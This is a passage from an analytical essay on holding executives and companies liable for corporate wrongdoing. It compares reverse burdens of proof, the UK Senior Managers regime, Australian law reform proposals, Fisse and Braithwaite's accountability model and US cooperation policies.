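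French prosecutors are using existing law on complicity to pursue the head of a platform. In August 2024 police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed at an airport near Paris. Judges placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of complicity in crimes committed through the app, including drug dealing and the distribution of child sexual abuse images. The most serious suspected offence, complicity in running a platform to enable illegal transactions by an organised gang, carries up to 10 years in prison. Durov denies wrongdoing and has said it is absurd to hold a platform's head responsible for its users' crimes.

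Complicity is a form of accessorial liability, so prosecutors would have to prove that Durov knowingly helped. Their approach is closer to the British model than it first looks, because it draws on Telegram's response to legal requests for information. They said the company had almost never answered these requests, and refusing to hand over the information is one of the suspected offences. An ignored request is good evidence that somebody at the company knew of a problem, but prosecutors would still have to connect it to Durov himself. The judges lifted the remaining limits on his travel in November 2025, and the case does not appear to have reached trial.

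A French investigation of X, formerly Twitter, began in January 2025 with complaints about its algorithms. It later expanded to sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial that X's chatbot, Grok, had produced. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April. Such a summons is not a charge. X has denied wrongdoing and called the investigation political. No trial appears to have followed.

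### Lawful speech, local staff and leaders abroad

Critics fear that managers who could go to prison will remove anything doubtful, since these offences punish leaving too much up but never taking too much down. Defenders can reply that a moderator's mistake about one post does not make anyone criminally liable, because the section 138 offence applies only after Ofcom has given an order. This is a fair answer for individual posts but a weaker one for whole systems. A company that wants to stay well clear of an order will set its filters cautiously, and its users have no say in that.

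The 48-hour rule puts some added pressure on platforms, since they often cannot tell from a picture whether the person shown agreed to share it. People who report images must declare that they are acting in good faith, and Baroness Levitt told the Lords that the government was strengthening safeguards against malicious reports.

Another worry is that the law could punish staff who answer to the regulator but do not control the company. While Parliament was debating the law, the barristers' chambers Fountain Court asked in *The Online Safety Bill* (2023) whether it would make Britain the riskiest place in the world to be a compliance officer. A company run from California might well name its head of compliance in London as the person who answers to the regulator, though that person can ask engineers for data but cannot make them hand it over. The Act offers some protection by requiring the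 company to choose someone who could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance. A manager who asked for the data in writing, reported the refusal to the company's most senior executives and still did not receive it would also have a strong case that they took all reasonable steps.

Other countries have shown that pressure on local staff can be effective. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in the country. X closed its office in Brazil in 2024, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. British law has more safeguards than Russian law, but in both countries employees who live there are the easiest to arrest.

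The heads of platforms are often hard to prosecute. Henrietta Ronson, a lawyer at Corker Binning, welcomed the intimate-image offence for shifting the burden from victims to "those with operational control", but pointed out that many of the relevant decision makers are based abroad (New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026)). The Act covers officers of foreign companies, but Britain would need another country's help to bring them to court. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and disobeying Ofcom is unlikely to be a crime in the United States, where many politicians already regard the Act as overreach.

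Durov's arrest shows that an executive who lives abroad can still be arrested while travelling. A charge in Britain would at least make some executives consider that risk when planning their travel. It might also change how a company behaves. A month after the arrest, Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov said little had changed, because Telegram could already disclose such data in most countries.

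Directors of small firms may be the easiest people to prosecute, though politicians seldom mention them. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act covers about 25,000 British providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees. The director of a business that small probably reads Ofcom's letters personally, so prosecutors would have little trouble showing who knew, as with the small firms in the Australian count.

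## What changes when an executive must prove that they took reasonable steps?

In Britain's largest banks, unlike in most small firms, it was very hard to see who knew about a problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament therefore decided that senior bankers should have to prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their bank's breaches. The government withdrew the rule less than five months before it was due to start, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

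### Why regulators could not find anyone to punish

Under the Approved Persons Regime, anyone taking an important job at a bank already needed the regulator's approval, and the regulator could later fine or ban them. But it had to prove that the person had broken its principles of conduct or had been "knowingly concerned" in the bank's own breach. *Reversing the Burden*, a 2017 law journal article by Kinghorn, describes approval as a single hurdle. Applicants had to show that they were fit for the job, but once they were in it, the regulator had to prove that they were unfit, even if the job had grown far beyond what it had approved.

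In 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, to examine the banks' conduct. Its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, criticised "an accountability firewall of collective responsibility". Committees took the large decisions and executives delegated the rest, so it was hard to hold any one senior banker responsible.

Lord McFall, a Labour member of the commission, later gave the House of Lords an example, recorded in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015). A trader at the Swiss bank UBS had lost more than $2 billion. Four of the bank's executives told the commission that they had not known what he was doing and had learned of the loss from Bloomberg's news service. The regulator investigated, but "the trail went cold". McFall recalled the regulator explaining that the bank had no organisational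 chart good enough to show who was culpable. He thought executives were content to look incompetent if it kept them from looking guilty.

Mark Garnier, a Conservative member, went further and told the Commons that the old rules had the effect of "forcing senior managers to create ignorance" about their own banks, according to Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords] Debate* (2016). "Forcing" is probably too strong, but a manager who knew about a breach was easier to punish than one who did not.

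### Naming the manager and presuming responsibility

The regulator often could not tell whose job it was to prevent a breach. When it could, it struggled to prove that the person had done the job badly. The commission proposed a separate remedy for each problem.

To settle whose job it was, banks would assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or leaving a decision to a committee. This became the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out for the regulators what that person answers for. The firm also draws up a responsibilities map, showing how its management is organised and who holds which responsibility. (The "certification" part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm. The firm itself must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs.)

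The other remedy was the presumption of responsibility, which Parliament enacted in 2013. The regulator would first have to show that the bank had broken a rule in the part of the business the manager was responsible for. The manager would then be liable unless they showed that they had taken the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. The manager therefore bore the legal burden on that one point. The penalties were fines, restrictions and bans, not prison. The commission also recommended a crime of reckless management, for which the prosecution would have had to prove recklessness.

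Ministers had suggested something simpler, a presumption that directors of a failed bank should not run another. The commission called this "a blunt instrument". The presumption would probably not have applied to most of the recent scandals, including the rescues of the banks RBS and HBOS, and it could have discouraged good directors from joining a struggling bank.

If the company in the example case were a bank, the vice-president's statement of responsibilities might well cover the business discussed in the engineer's report. The vice-president would then have to justify shelving the report. The chief executive, if responsible for the same area, would have to show something like a working system for getting warnings to the top. Neither could escape liability just because the regulator had no evidence of what they did.

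### Why the government withdrew the presumption

On 15 October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would replace the presumption with a "duty of responsibility". Senior managers would still have to take reasonable steps, but the regulator would have to prove that they had failed to do so.

According to HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), the government dropped the reverse burden mainly because it now wanted to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry, around 60,000 firms. Most were much smaller than banks and had simpler hierarchies, so the Treasury considered a reverse burden disproportionate for them. It thought the same of credit unions, small savings and loan cooperatives that were already in the banking regime and often relied on volunteer managers. It also wanted the same rule for all firms.

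The Treasury's estimates partly support this argument. Of about 10,000 senior managers in the original banking regime, 6,450 worked at credit unions and 3,100 at banks and the largest investment firms. The presumption would therefore have applied mostly to people who had nothing to do with the crisis. But the government could have exempted credit unions and kept the presumption for the big banks. The government's opponents wanted to keep the presumption for banking when the regime expanded. The Conservative peer Lord Gold replied that a two-tier system would be unfair and could distort competition.

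Other reasons had less to do with small firms. Financier Worldwide's *Senior Managers Regime* (2015) lists higher compliance costs and a possible challenge under European human rights law, which limits reverse burdens. Tracey McDermott, then acting head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called the presumption "one, small element of the reforms" and suggested it risked distracting managers from the others. Her predecessor, Martin Wheatley, had called it a "key tool". Lord Garel-Jones told the Lords he had been advised that many foreign bankers would have refused to work in London under the presumption, but he offered no figures. The ALRC heard a similar warning about Australian executives in 2019, but found little evidence for it and thought companies could pay them more.

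The Labour peer Lord Eatwell called the withdrawal of the reverse burden a "spineless surrender to industry lobbying". Simon Morris, a lawyer quoted in CMS Law-Now's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, thought it the most astonishing regulatory U-turn in decades, but doubted that the reverse burden would have made much difference. He thought the burden mattered because it signalled that Britain was hostile to finance.

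Much of the debate in the Lords was about fairness. An earlier law firm briefing, CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), had questioned the fairness of making an individual prove what a regulator could not disprove. Supporters could answer that the manager, unlike the regulator, was there. The Bishop of Southwark objected that the rule would demand of bankers "something required in no other sphere of work", as Church in Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015) records. He added that the Archbishop of Canterbury, as a member of the commission, had argued against the reverse burden but signed the report after losing the argument.

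The bishop was wrong about other spheres of work. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, pointed out a month later that British workplace safety law already makes employers prove they did everything reasonably practicable to protect their workers, and that courts can imprison people under it (Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL]* (2015)). He asked why that was too much to ask of bankers, who faced only disciplinary proceedings. The comparison is imperfect because a large employer usually has more records and lawyers than one manager does, although senior bankers usually have good access to lawyers too.

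An amendment to restore the presumption failed in December 2015 by 200 votes to 198, according to City A.M.'s *Labour and Lib Dem peers fail to block government u-turn*. Kramer, who had sat on the commission, called the presumption the most potent weapon Parliament could have given regulators in *Susan Kramer writes … Holding bankers to account*. In HuffPost's *Osborne's Present to Senior Bankers*, a Labour critic complained that the government was abolishing the presumption without evidence of how it worked in practice. Ignorance alone would not have been a defence, so the same article was mistaken in describing the rule as making bankers prove that they did not know of bad practices.

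### The duty of responsibility

To penalise a senior manager under the replacement duty, Kinghorn explains, the regulator must prove four things on the balance of probabilities:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The person was a senior manager there at the time.
- The person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

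The regulator can usually establish the middle two points from the firm's own statements and map, and it may already have settled a case with the firm over the breach. The dispute is therefore often about the last point, the only one on which the presumption would have moved the burden of proof. Kinghorn wants Britain to bring back the presumption because the regulator may still be unable to prove what a particular manager did.

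There appears to be no published total of cases under the duty, and the best-known penalties for senior managers are for breaches of the regime's separate conduct rules. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Because the fine was for his own conduct, they did not need to decide whether he had supervised anyone properly.

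In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when a move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system. This breached a conduct rule very similar to the duty of responsibility. Abarca settled, so no tribunal decided what reasonable steps would have been.

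A handful of penalties can't show whether the new burden is too heavy for regulators to meet. There may be few penalties because managers are behaving better or because regulators aren't trying to impose them. Whether the regime has changed bankers' behavior is a separate question.

The government has since tried to reduce the regime's burden. In July 2025 it and the regulators began consulting on reforms, which the law firm HSF Kramer says aim to halve that burden. The regulators published a first set of changes on 22 April 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Most took effect two days later, and changes to reporting followed in July (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026)).

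A bill introduced in the Lords on 19 May 2026 is meant to make the changes that need legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* expects these to include removing the certification rules, with their yearly checks, from statute so that regulators can design lighter ones. The topics listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) include statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, but not the duty of responsibility. If simpler documents were vaguer, it would again be harder to show whose job it was to prevent a breach.

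### Australia's graded scheme

The British argument was about two rules, but a third is possible between them. In 2012 the Council of Australian Governments, a forum of national and state leaders, published guidelines that sort directors' criminal liability for a company's offence into three types. The ALRC sets them out in the discussion paper for its corporate crime inquiry. The table applies them to a reasonable-steps defence, assuming the prosecution has already proved everything else.

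| Type | Who must prove what | No evidence of the director's precautions | Evidence evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the director failed to take reasonable steps | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| 2 | The director must produce some evidence of reasonable steps, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction | Acquittal |
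| 3 | The director must prove reasonable steps on the balance of probabilities | Conviction | Conviction |

Type 2 imposes only an evidential burden. Directors must say what they did, which a regulator may have no other way of learning, but they do not lose if the court is unsure. The defence of powerlessness in American food and drug law works similarly. The British presumption of responsibility would have been a civil version of Type 3, and the duty that replaced it is close to Type 1.

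The guidelines favour Type 1 and allow the others only with a clear justification, but older statutes often go further. If an Australian company commits a tax offence, for example, anyone who takes part in managing the company is also guilty unless they prove that they neither helped commit the offence nor were knowingly concerned in it. The ALRC's *When Should Officers be Liable for Corporate Crime?* found 26 provisions in 18 federal statutes that make individuals liable for what a company or its staff did, and fewer than a third of them required proof that the officer was at fault.

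### The ALRC's Proposals 9 and 10

In November 2019 the ALRC proposed to replace most of this with a single rule. Under Proposal 9, if a company committed a relevant offence, any officer "in a position to influence" its conduct in the matter would face a civil penalty unless they proved they had taken reasonable measures to prevent the offence. Under Proposal 10, an officer who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly failed to take such measures would commit a crime, and the prosecution would have to prove that state of mind.

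Several existing statutes reverse the burden of proof but forbid prison for anyone convicted as a result. The ALRC thought this protection too weak, because a conviction can still ruin someone's reputation or cost them a licence, so it preferred to confine the reverse burden to civil penalties. It also wanted to reach the chief executives and department heads who run a company from day to day, since it had heard that some used opaque reporting lines to shield themselves.

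The Australian Institute of Company Directors, which had opposed reverse burdens in an earlier inquiry, now published an article by law professor Pamela Hanrahan that called Proposal 9 "flawed and dangerous". She argued that it attacked a basic protection for citizens before regulators had tested the limits of existing law. She also noted that the regulator would have to prove only that an executive could influence the company's conduct, which is different from being able to prevent an offence. She described the penalty as uninsurable, which seems to conflict with the ALRC's later finding that insurance can usually cover civil penalties.

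Her best argument was that Proposal 9, unlike banking rules, did not require a company to decide in advance who was responsible for what. An officer might never have discussed with their employer how far their authority went. In the example case, the vice-president and the chief executive would both have to prove that they took reasonable measures. So might the finance chief who set the safety budget and the head of engineering who could have taken the report elsewhere. Each could honestly have believed that one of the others was responsible.

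The ALRC had considered a model based on the banking rules but thought them too new and untested. It said its proposals would merely harmonise existing liability and give it "a more general application". Applying that liability more generally is a substantial change, and the discussion paper accepted that in some cases regulators would no longer have to prove fault. But it said that careful officers would have a clear defence, and that official guidance could explain what counted as reasonable for companies of different sizes.

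The ALRC withdrew Proposal 9 after most submissions opposed it, and requested a review instead. It apparently timed the review so that there would be some experience of named responsibilities in finance before anyone tried a general rule.

### An invented example: 100 managers

Suppose 100 managers each run an area in which their company broke the law. Sixty took reasonable steps and 40 did not. In half of each group, the evidence proves whether the manager took reasonable steps. In the other half, there is no useful evidence either way, so whoever bears the legal burden of proof loses.

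If the regulator bears the burden of proof, 20 of the 40 managers at fault are penalised and no innocent manager is. If the managers bear it, all 40 are penalised, but so are the 30 innocent managers who cannot prove that they took reasonable steps.

Fewer innocent managers are penalised if they know about the rule and prepare for it. If 90% of the innocent managers keep records that prove they took reasonable steps, only six innocent managers are penalised.

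| Who bears the burden | At fault and penalised | At fault but escape | Innocent but penalised | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Manager | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Manager, and 90% of the innocent keep decisive records | 40 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| As above, but 14 managers at fault also have convincing paperwork | 26 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If punishing an innocent manager is as bad as clearing one at fault, the reverse burden does better once more than two-thirds of the innocent can prove their case. But most people think punishing the innocent is worse. Someone who thinks it ten times worse would accept punishing at most two innocent managers to catch 20 more who were at fault, so 58 of the 60 innocent managers would need decisive records. Expecting that many to have them might be too much when the penalty is a ban from their profession, but less so when it is a modest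 fine.

The last row of the table shows what happens when managers at fault prepare too. Of the 20 at fault against whom there was no decisive evidence, 14 now have a file good enough to persuade a tribunal. Compared with leaving the burden on the regulator, reversing it then means that only six more managers at fault are held liable, along with six innocent ones.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The British presumption never operated, and the ALRC described many of the Australian provisions as untested. The example also leaves out any effect on the managers' behaviour. If the threat of having to prove their case made some of the 40 do their jobs properly, there would be fewer breaches.

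### Do good records show care or only paperwork?

Lord Pannick, a barrister who sits in the Lords, argued that regulators could manage without a reverse burden. They have wide powers to obtain evidence, and if a manager left no document trail, he said, the regulator would "rely precisely on that" to prove a failure to take reasonable steps. But the 30 innocent managers in the example may also have left no trail, and a tribunal that always treated missing records as proof of fault would penalise them even though the regulator formally bore the burden. A sensible tribunal would do so only where a careful manager would have written something down. Missing records can therefore count against a manager under either rule, which makes the two rules less different and gives managers a reason to keep records under both.

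Records don't necessarily mean that anyone was careful, though. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that before the crisis, banks had built "Potemkin villages" of governance, which looked like effective control but were not. A manager can hold monthly risk meetings, file the minutes and ignore what people said. Australia's banking regulator, APRA, reviewed how the largest banks were applying an earlier version of the country's accountability regime and found that they could improve how they monitored what their accountable executives were actually doing. The Bank for International Settlements says that a main challenge for regimes like Britain's is deciding what counts as reasonable steps.

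Under Australia's federal environmental law, a court considers whether an officer arranged regular compliance checks, acted on the resulting recommendations, trained staff, and acted when they learned of a breach. Checks and training are easy to document. Action on a recommendation is harder to fake, because somebody else had to receive an order, spend money or stop work, and they will usually have their own records. A file that contains only assurances is weaker evidence. TSB had a letter from its supplier about its readiness for the new computer system, but the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the bank could rely on it.

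In the example case, the vice-president might have written "reviewed, not credible" on the engineer's report. The note would prove that the vice-president read the report, but it would not help much without evidence that someone checked, such as a second engineer's test results. The chief executive might produce signed statements from every division that there were no serious dangers. It would be more convincing if, some months before the harm, the chief executive had picked a few engineers' reports at random and asked what had become of them.

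## Can a company be made to show who knew and who concealed?

Making managers prove that they took reasonable steps helps only if the authorities know which managers to accuse. If the authorities don't know, they can put pressure on the company, which holds the files and employs the witnesses. They can do this in three ways, which people often conflate when debating executive liability.

A duty to identify requires the company to find out who was responsible and tell a court or regulator. A presumption of knowledge means the law treats the company as having known of a violation, or as being at fault for it, unless the company proves otherwise. An adverse inference is a court's conclusion that records the company destroyed or failed to produce would have damaged its case. Only a duty to identify is meant to produce names. A presumption of knowledge makes the company easier to convict, so prosecutors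 may have less reason to find out who actually knew.

### Fisse and Braithwaite's accountability model

The best-known proposal for requiring companies to identify who was responsible is the accountability model in *The Allocation of Responsibility for Corporate Crime* (Fisse and Braithwaite, 1988), which uses companies' own disciplinary systems. The prosecutor first proves that someone acting for the company did the prohibited act, without yet having to prove anyone's state of mind. The court then orders the company to investigate who was responsible, discipline them, and report on the steps it has taken.

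The court reviews the report. If the investigation was thorough and the discipline was appropriate, the company escapes criminal liability. If the report is a whitewash, the company is criminally liable for its response, and so are the senior managers whom the court told to carry out the order.

Fisse calls this kind of blame reactive fault. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, defines it as failing to react responsibly to crime detected within the organisation, and would judge the reaction by its good faith and by what the company does to right the wrong. This helps a prosecutor because the relevant conduct is recent and the managers knew exactly what they had to do. Failing to react responsibly is much like disobeying an order from Ofcom, except that this order is to find the people responsible.

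Fisse and Braithwaite's later book, *Corporations, Crime, and Accountability* (1993), built the model into a "pyramid" of enforcement. A regulator would begin with voluntary assurances and formal agreements, go to court if those failed, and keep the harshest penalties for companies that persistently refused to cooperate. Companies would also settle in advance who was responsible for what, as banks now do in their responsibilities maps.

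Most of the people a company identified would not go to prison, but they might lose a job or a bonus, or have to help repair the damage. Braithwaite wants to reach everyone responsible, including outside auditors and other firms that helped, but with no more punishment than prevention requires. He thinks regulators who meet resistance should "widen the circle" before they escalate. If the ten people most responsible for a violation all resist, the regulator should call another meeting and persuade the chair of the board to come. Braithwaite saw this work when he was a regulator. The chair, shocked by the chief executive's cover-up, fired the chief executive and compensated the victims. This is only one case, however, and Braithwaite supports the method.

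In the example case, an honest investigation would quickly reach the vice-president, because the engineer can say who received the report. Going further would depend on whoever wrote the summary. That person might say the chief executive had asked not to see bad news, or might never have been told about the danger. In the second case, the company might discipline the chief executive for running a poor reporting system, but there would be no evidence of a crime. The chief executive would face greater risk if the court had put them in charge of the investigation and they sent back a report blaming the engineer.

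No country appears to have adopted the whole model, but law reformers have borrowed parts of it. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Sentencing* (2003) recommended letting the state's courts order named officers of a convicted company to investigate its activities, take disciplinary action and return a "detailed and satisfactory compliance report". Courts could also order unannounced audits. In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended letting federal courts order internal discipline too. Both proposals apply only at sentencing, so a company can't use the report to avoid prosecution or conviction.

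British courts have a weaker power. Under the part of the corporate manslaughter law headed *Remedial orders and publicity orders*, a judge can order a convicted organisation to fix faults in its safety policies, systems or practices, but only if the prosecution applies for this. The provision doesn't require the organisation to say whose faults they were. A similar power in workplace safety law dates from 1974, but apparently no court had used it by early 1999, according to the NSW Law Reform Commission.

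### Leniency for companies that name people

American prosecutors pursue a similar aim by bargaining with companies, which can receive a smaller penalty or avoid prosecution if they cooperate. In September 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperation unless it handed over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved, whatever their seniority. Laufer (2019), in *Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, cites critics who responded by calling the company a "snitch".

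The Justice Department has changed its rule on whom a cooperating company must identify several times. In 2018 it narrowed the requirement to people who were "substantially involved", partly because companies were spending heavily to track down everyone with a minor role. In 2021 it again required companies to identify everyone involved. Under the Criminal Division's policy, revised in May 2025, a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can now expect no prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, and one that falls slightly short can have its fine cut by up to 75%. In March 2026 the department extended a version of this policy to nearly all its corporate criminal cases, and cooperation still includes identifying the people responsible.

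This differs from the accountability model because a company can choose to say nothing and accept the risk, and because prosecutors, rather than a judge, usually decide whether a company that cooperates has named the right people.

The results are modest. Braithwaite cites a count of 414 individual prosecutions connected with 306 American settlements that let companies avoid conviction. Brandon Garrett, who collected the data, found that about two-thirds of the settlements led to no charges against individuals, so all the prosecutions came from the remaining third. Most of the people charged were not top executives. His data end before the Yates memo, so they can't show whether it helped.

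Many companies never name anyone because they don't report the violation. Coffee (2022) argues that American companies rarely report themselves despite the rewards, and describes the system as "more carrots than sticks". The Parliament of Australia's *Encouraging self-reporting by corporations* found that companies had reported only eight of 57 foreign bribery allegations that Australian authorities evaluated or investigated. Braithwaite notes that scholars disagree about self-reporting in American foreign bribery cases. One sees strong evidence that it has grown, while Jennifer Arlen finds in her own data that fewer than a third of cases began with a self-report, and that large cases were less likely to.

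Coffee and Arlen both think that a company gives up its executives only when it is in danger itself, so Coffee does not conclude that prosecutors should forget about companies and concentrate on executives. Buell (2022) defends corporate liability on the related ground that it gives a company a reason to investigate rather than cover up, provided that the company gets something for sharing the results. If they are right, abolishing corporate liability to focus on individuals would make them harder to catch.

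### Failure-to-prevent offences and presumed knowledge

A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company guilty of not stopping a wrong that someone committed for it, unless the company proves that its precautions were adequate or reasonable. *Failure to prevent* (Fisher, 2025) lists British versions for bribery, helping people evade tax and, most recently, fraud. Fisher considers the approach an opportunity for companies as well as a burden.

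The fraud offence is in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 and came into force in September 2025. It applies to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The prosecution must prove that an employee, agent or other associate committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

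Section 199 reverses the burden of proof on a company's precautions, but not on what its executives knew. Proving that the board knew nothing of the fraud is no defence if the company's procedures were poor. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone senior knew, and directors and managers aren't liable under the offence. Prosecutors can still prosecute whoever committed the fraud, but they need separate evidence for that.

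The offence also depends on what the company did before the wrong, whereas reactive fault depends on what it did afterwards. At Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment firm, a new chief executive discovered that staff had paid bribes to win contracts. The company investigated, dismissed those responsible and reported itself to the police. Two individuals pleaded guilty, but in 2018 a jury still convicted the company of failing to prevent bribery because its earlier precautions were inadequate. Under Fisse and Braithwaite's model, its response would probably have spared it a conviction.

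A true presumption of knowledge is less common. O'Sullivan explains that criminal law developed around individual people, which makes it hard to say what a company intended or knew. Some American courts have combined what several employees knew, so that a company can "know" something that no single employee fully knew. Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to a presumption. If a senior manager knowingly took part in an offence, the law attributes the manager's state of mind to the company unless the company proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct.

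The Code also allows a prosecutor to prove fault by showing that the company's culture tolerated or encouraged the violation. This proof doesn't depend on who made the decision, so it helps when nobody in particular did, but it also doesn't identify anyone. In the example case, pooled knowledge would make the company liable because the engineer knew of the danger and others knew that the product was still on sale. The chief executive's ignorance wouldn't change the result, so nobody would have to ask whether it was genuine.

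### The driver of a company car

British law already requires companies to identify drivers, and thousands do so every week. When a speed camera photographs a car, the police write to its registered keeper, who must tell them who was driving. Failing to do so is an offence under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. An individual keeper has a defence if they show that they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence.

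A company must prove, in addition, that it kept no record of who was driving and that keeping none was reasonable. This stops a firm from avoiding the duty by running a careless system for lending out its cars. Directors can be guilty too, under the same test of consent, connivance or neglect as in workplace safety law.

The maximum fine is only £1,000, and a company has no driving licence to lose, so it may choose to pay rather than name a valued employee. Some Australian states charge companies much larger fines than individuals for this reason. A rule that made companies name whoever had approved a dangerous product would have the same problem unless they stood to lose more by staying silent than by telling the truth.

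Identifying a driver is also unusually easy. Only one person can drive a car at a time, and the photograph shows the time and place. In the example case, the company might be able to name the person who received the engineer's report, but it could honestly give several answers to "who concealed the danger?" The vice-president set the report aside, someone else left it out of the summary, and the chief executive may have encouraged both of them without mentioning this report. A workable duty would have to require answers to narrower questions, such as who received the report, who decided what to do about it, and who approved the summary.

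### When records are missing

Courts have drawn conclusions from missing evidence for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Because the goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality.

Since 2015, a rule in American federal courts has limited when a judge in a civil case can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The judge must first find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order measures to repair the harm but cannot tell jurors to make this presumption. The rule is meant to prevent a mistake, such as a badly configured email server, from deciding a case.

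When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store, the judge told jurors they could infer that Google's deleted internal chats would have hurt its case. The chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to them even during litigation. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but the chats were only part of the evidence, so their effect on the verdict is unknown. The inference counted against Google rather than any of its executives.

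To extend an inference from the company to an executive, a court needs some link between the executive and the loss of evidence. As described earlier, a court sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg because it found that she had probably deleted emails from her own account. If someone in the example case had wiped every draft of the summary after the accident, a civil court might infer that the drafts mentioned the danger. But it would be unfair to infer that the chief executive had read them, unless the chief executive was involved in the deletion.

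An inference also doesn't help when nobody made a record. If executives discuss everything by telephone, no document is missing from the files. The absence of a record is a failure only if there was already a duty to keep one, as there in effect is for company cars. If the law required a written decision on every serious safety report, the vice-president would have had to write one or break the law.

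| Rule applied to the example case | Likely result for the company | Likely result for the vice-president | Likely result for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability model | Escapes conviction if its report is honest and it acts on it | Named and disciplined; possible prosecution | Named only if evidence links them to the omission; liable if they were responsible for a dishonest report |
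| US cooperation credit | Smaller penalty or none, if a crime was committed and it shares the facts | Named to prosecutors | Named only if the investigation finds involvement |
| Failure to prevent fraud, UK | Guilty if someone committed fraud for its benefit and it cannot prove reasonable procedures | Liable only if personally involved in the fraud | Same |
| Presumption of knowledge | Treated as knowing of the danger | No direct effect | No direct effect |
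| Adverse inference | Court may assume missing records were damaging | Affected if linked to the loss of records | Same |

### When the suspects run the investigation

When a company is made to investigate itself, the people in charge of the investigation may be the ones it should be investigating. A chief executive can choose the lawyers, set their questions and decide which departments they visit. Even directors who are not under suspicion may be reluctant to act. In an interview with Fisse and Braithwaite, one corporate leader used the term "pet rocks" for directors beholden to their chief executive.

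An internal investigation can also end up blaming the person who raised the alarm. *Internal Reviews, Scapegoating, and Transnational Criminal Justice* gives the example of Samherji, an Icelandic fishing group accused of paying bribes for fishing quotas in Namibia. Its senior executives denied knowledge and tried to blame the whistleblower, a former employee. In the example case, the engineer would be easy to blame in the same way, because the company could always claim that the warning should have been more forceful.

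The more common worry is that companies push blame down the hierarchy. Laufer warned about the perverse effects of this in 2002, long before the Yates memo. A company that has to name someone will tend to name the most senior person it is willing to lose. Braithwaite described a more organised version in 1984, based on interviews with drug industry executives. Some American companies had what executives called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who accepted the risk in return for promotion and could expect a safer post later if nothing went wrong.

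The vice-president in the example case is in this position without having agreed to it. Their name is on a document, and giving them up would satisfy most people. The vice-president did shelve the report, so naming them isn't scapegoating in itself, but it becomes scapegoating if the investigation stops there because stopping is convenient.

Companies can also name people whom a court later clears. In 2017 Tesco's British supermarket business agreed to pay £129 million to suspend a prosecution over overstated profits. The agreed statement of facts described three former executives as knowing about the misstatement. By the time the agreement became public in January 2019, all three had been acquitted, two of them because the judge found no case to answer. They were not parties to the agreement and had no chance to contest its account of them. *Revisiting and Re-Situating Deferred Prosecution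 Agreements in Australia* (Campbell, 2021) drew on the English experience when Australia was considering similar agreements. Supporters hoped these would reduce the risks and costs of trials, which they do partly by leaving the evidence untested.

### Privilege and silence

Lawyers usually run internal investigations, and attorney-client privilege often protects what employees tell them. In the United States, this privilege belongs to the company, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn* (1981). The company can therefore disclose an employee's interview against the employee's wishes, or keep it secret when the employee wants prosecutors to see it. The Justice Department doesn't require companies to waive privilege, but it does expect them to disclose the underlying facts.

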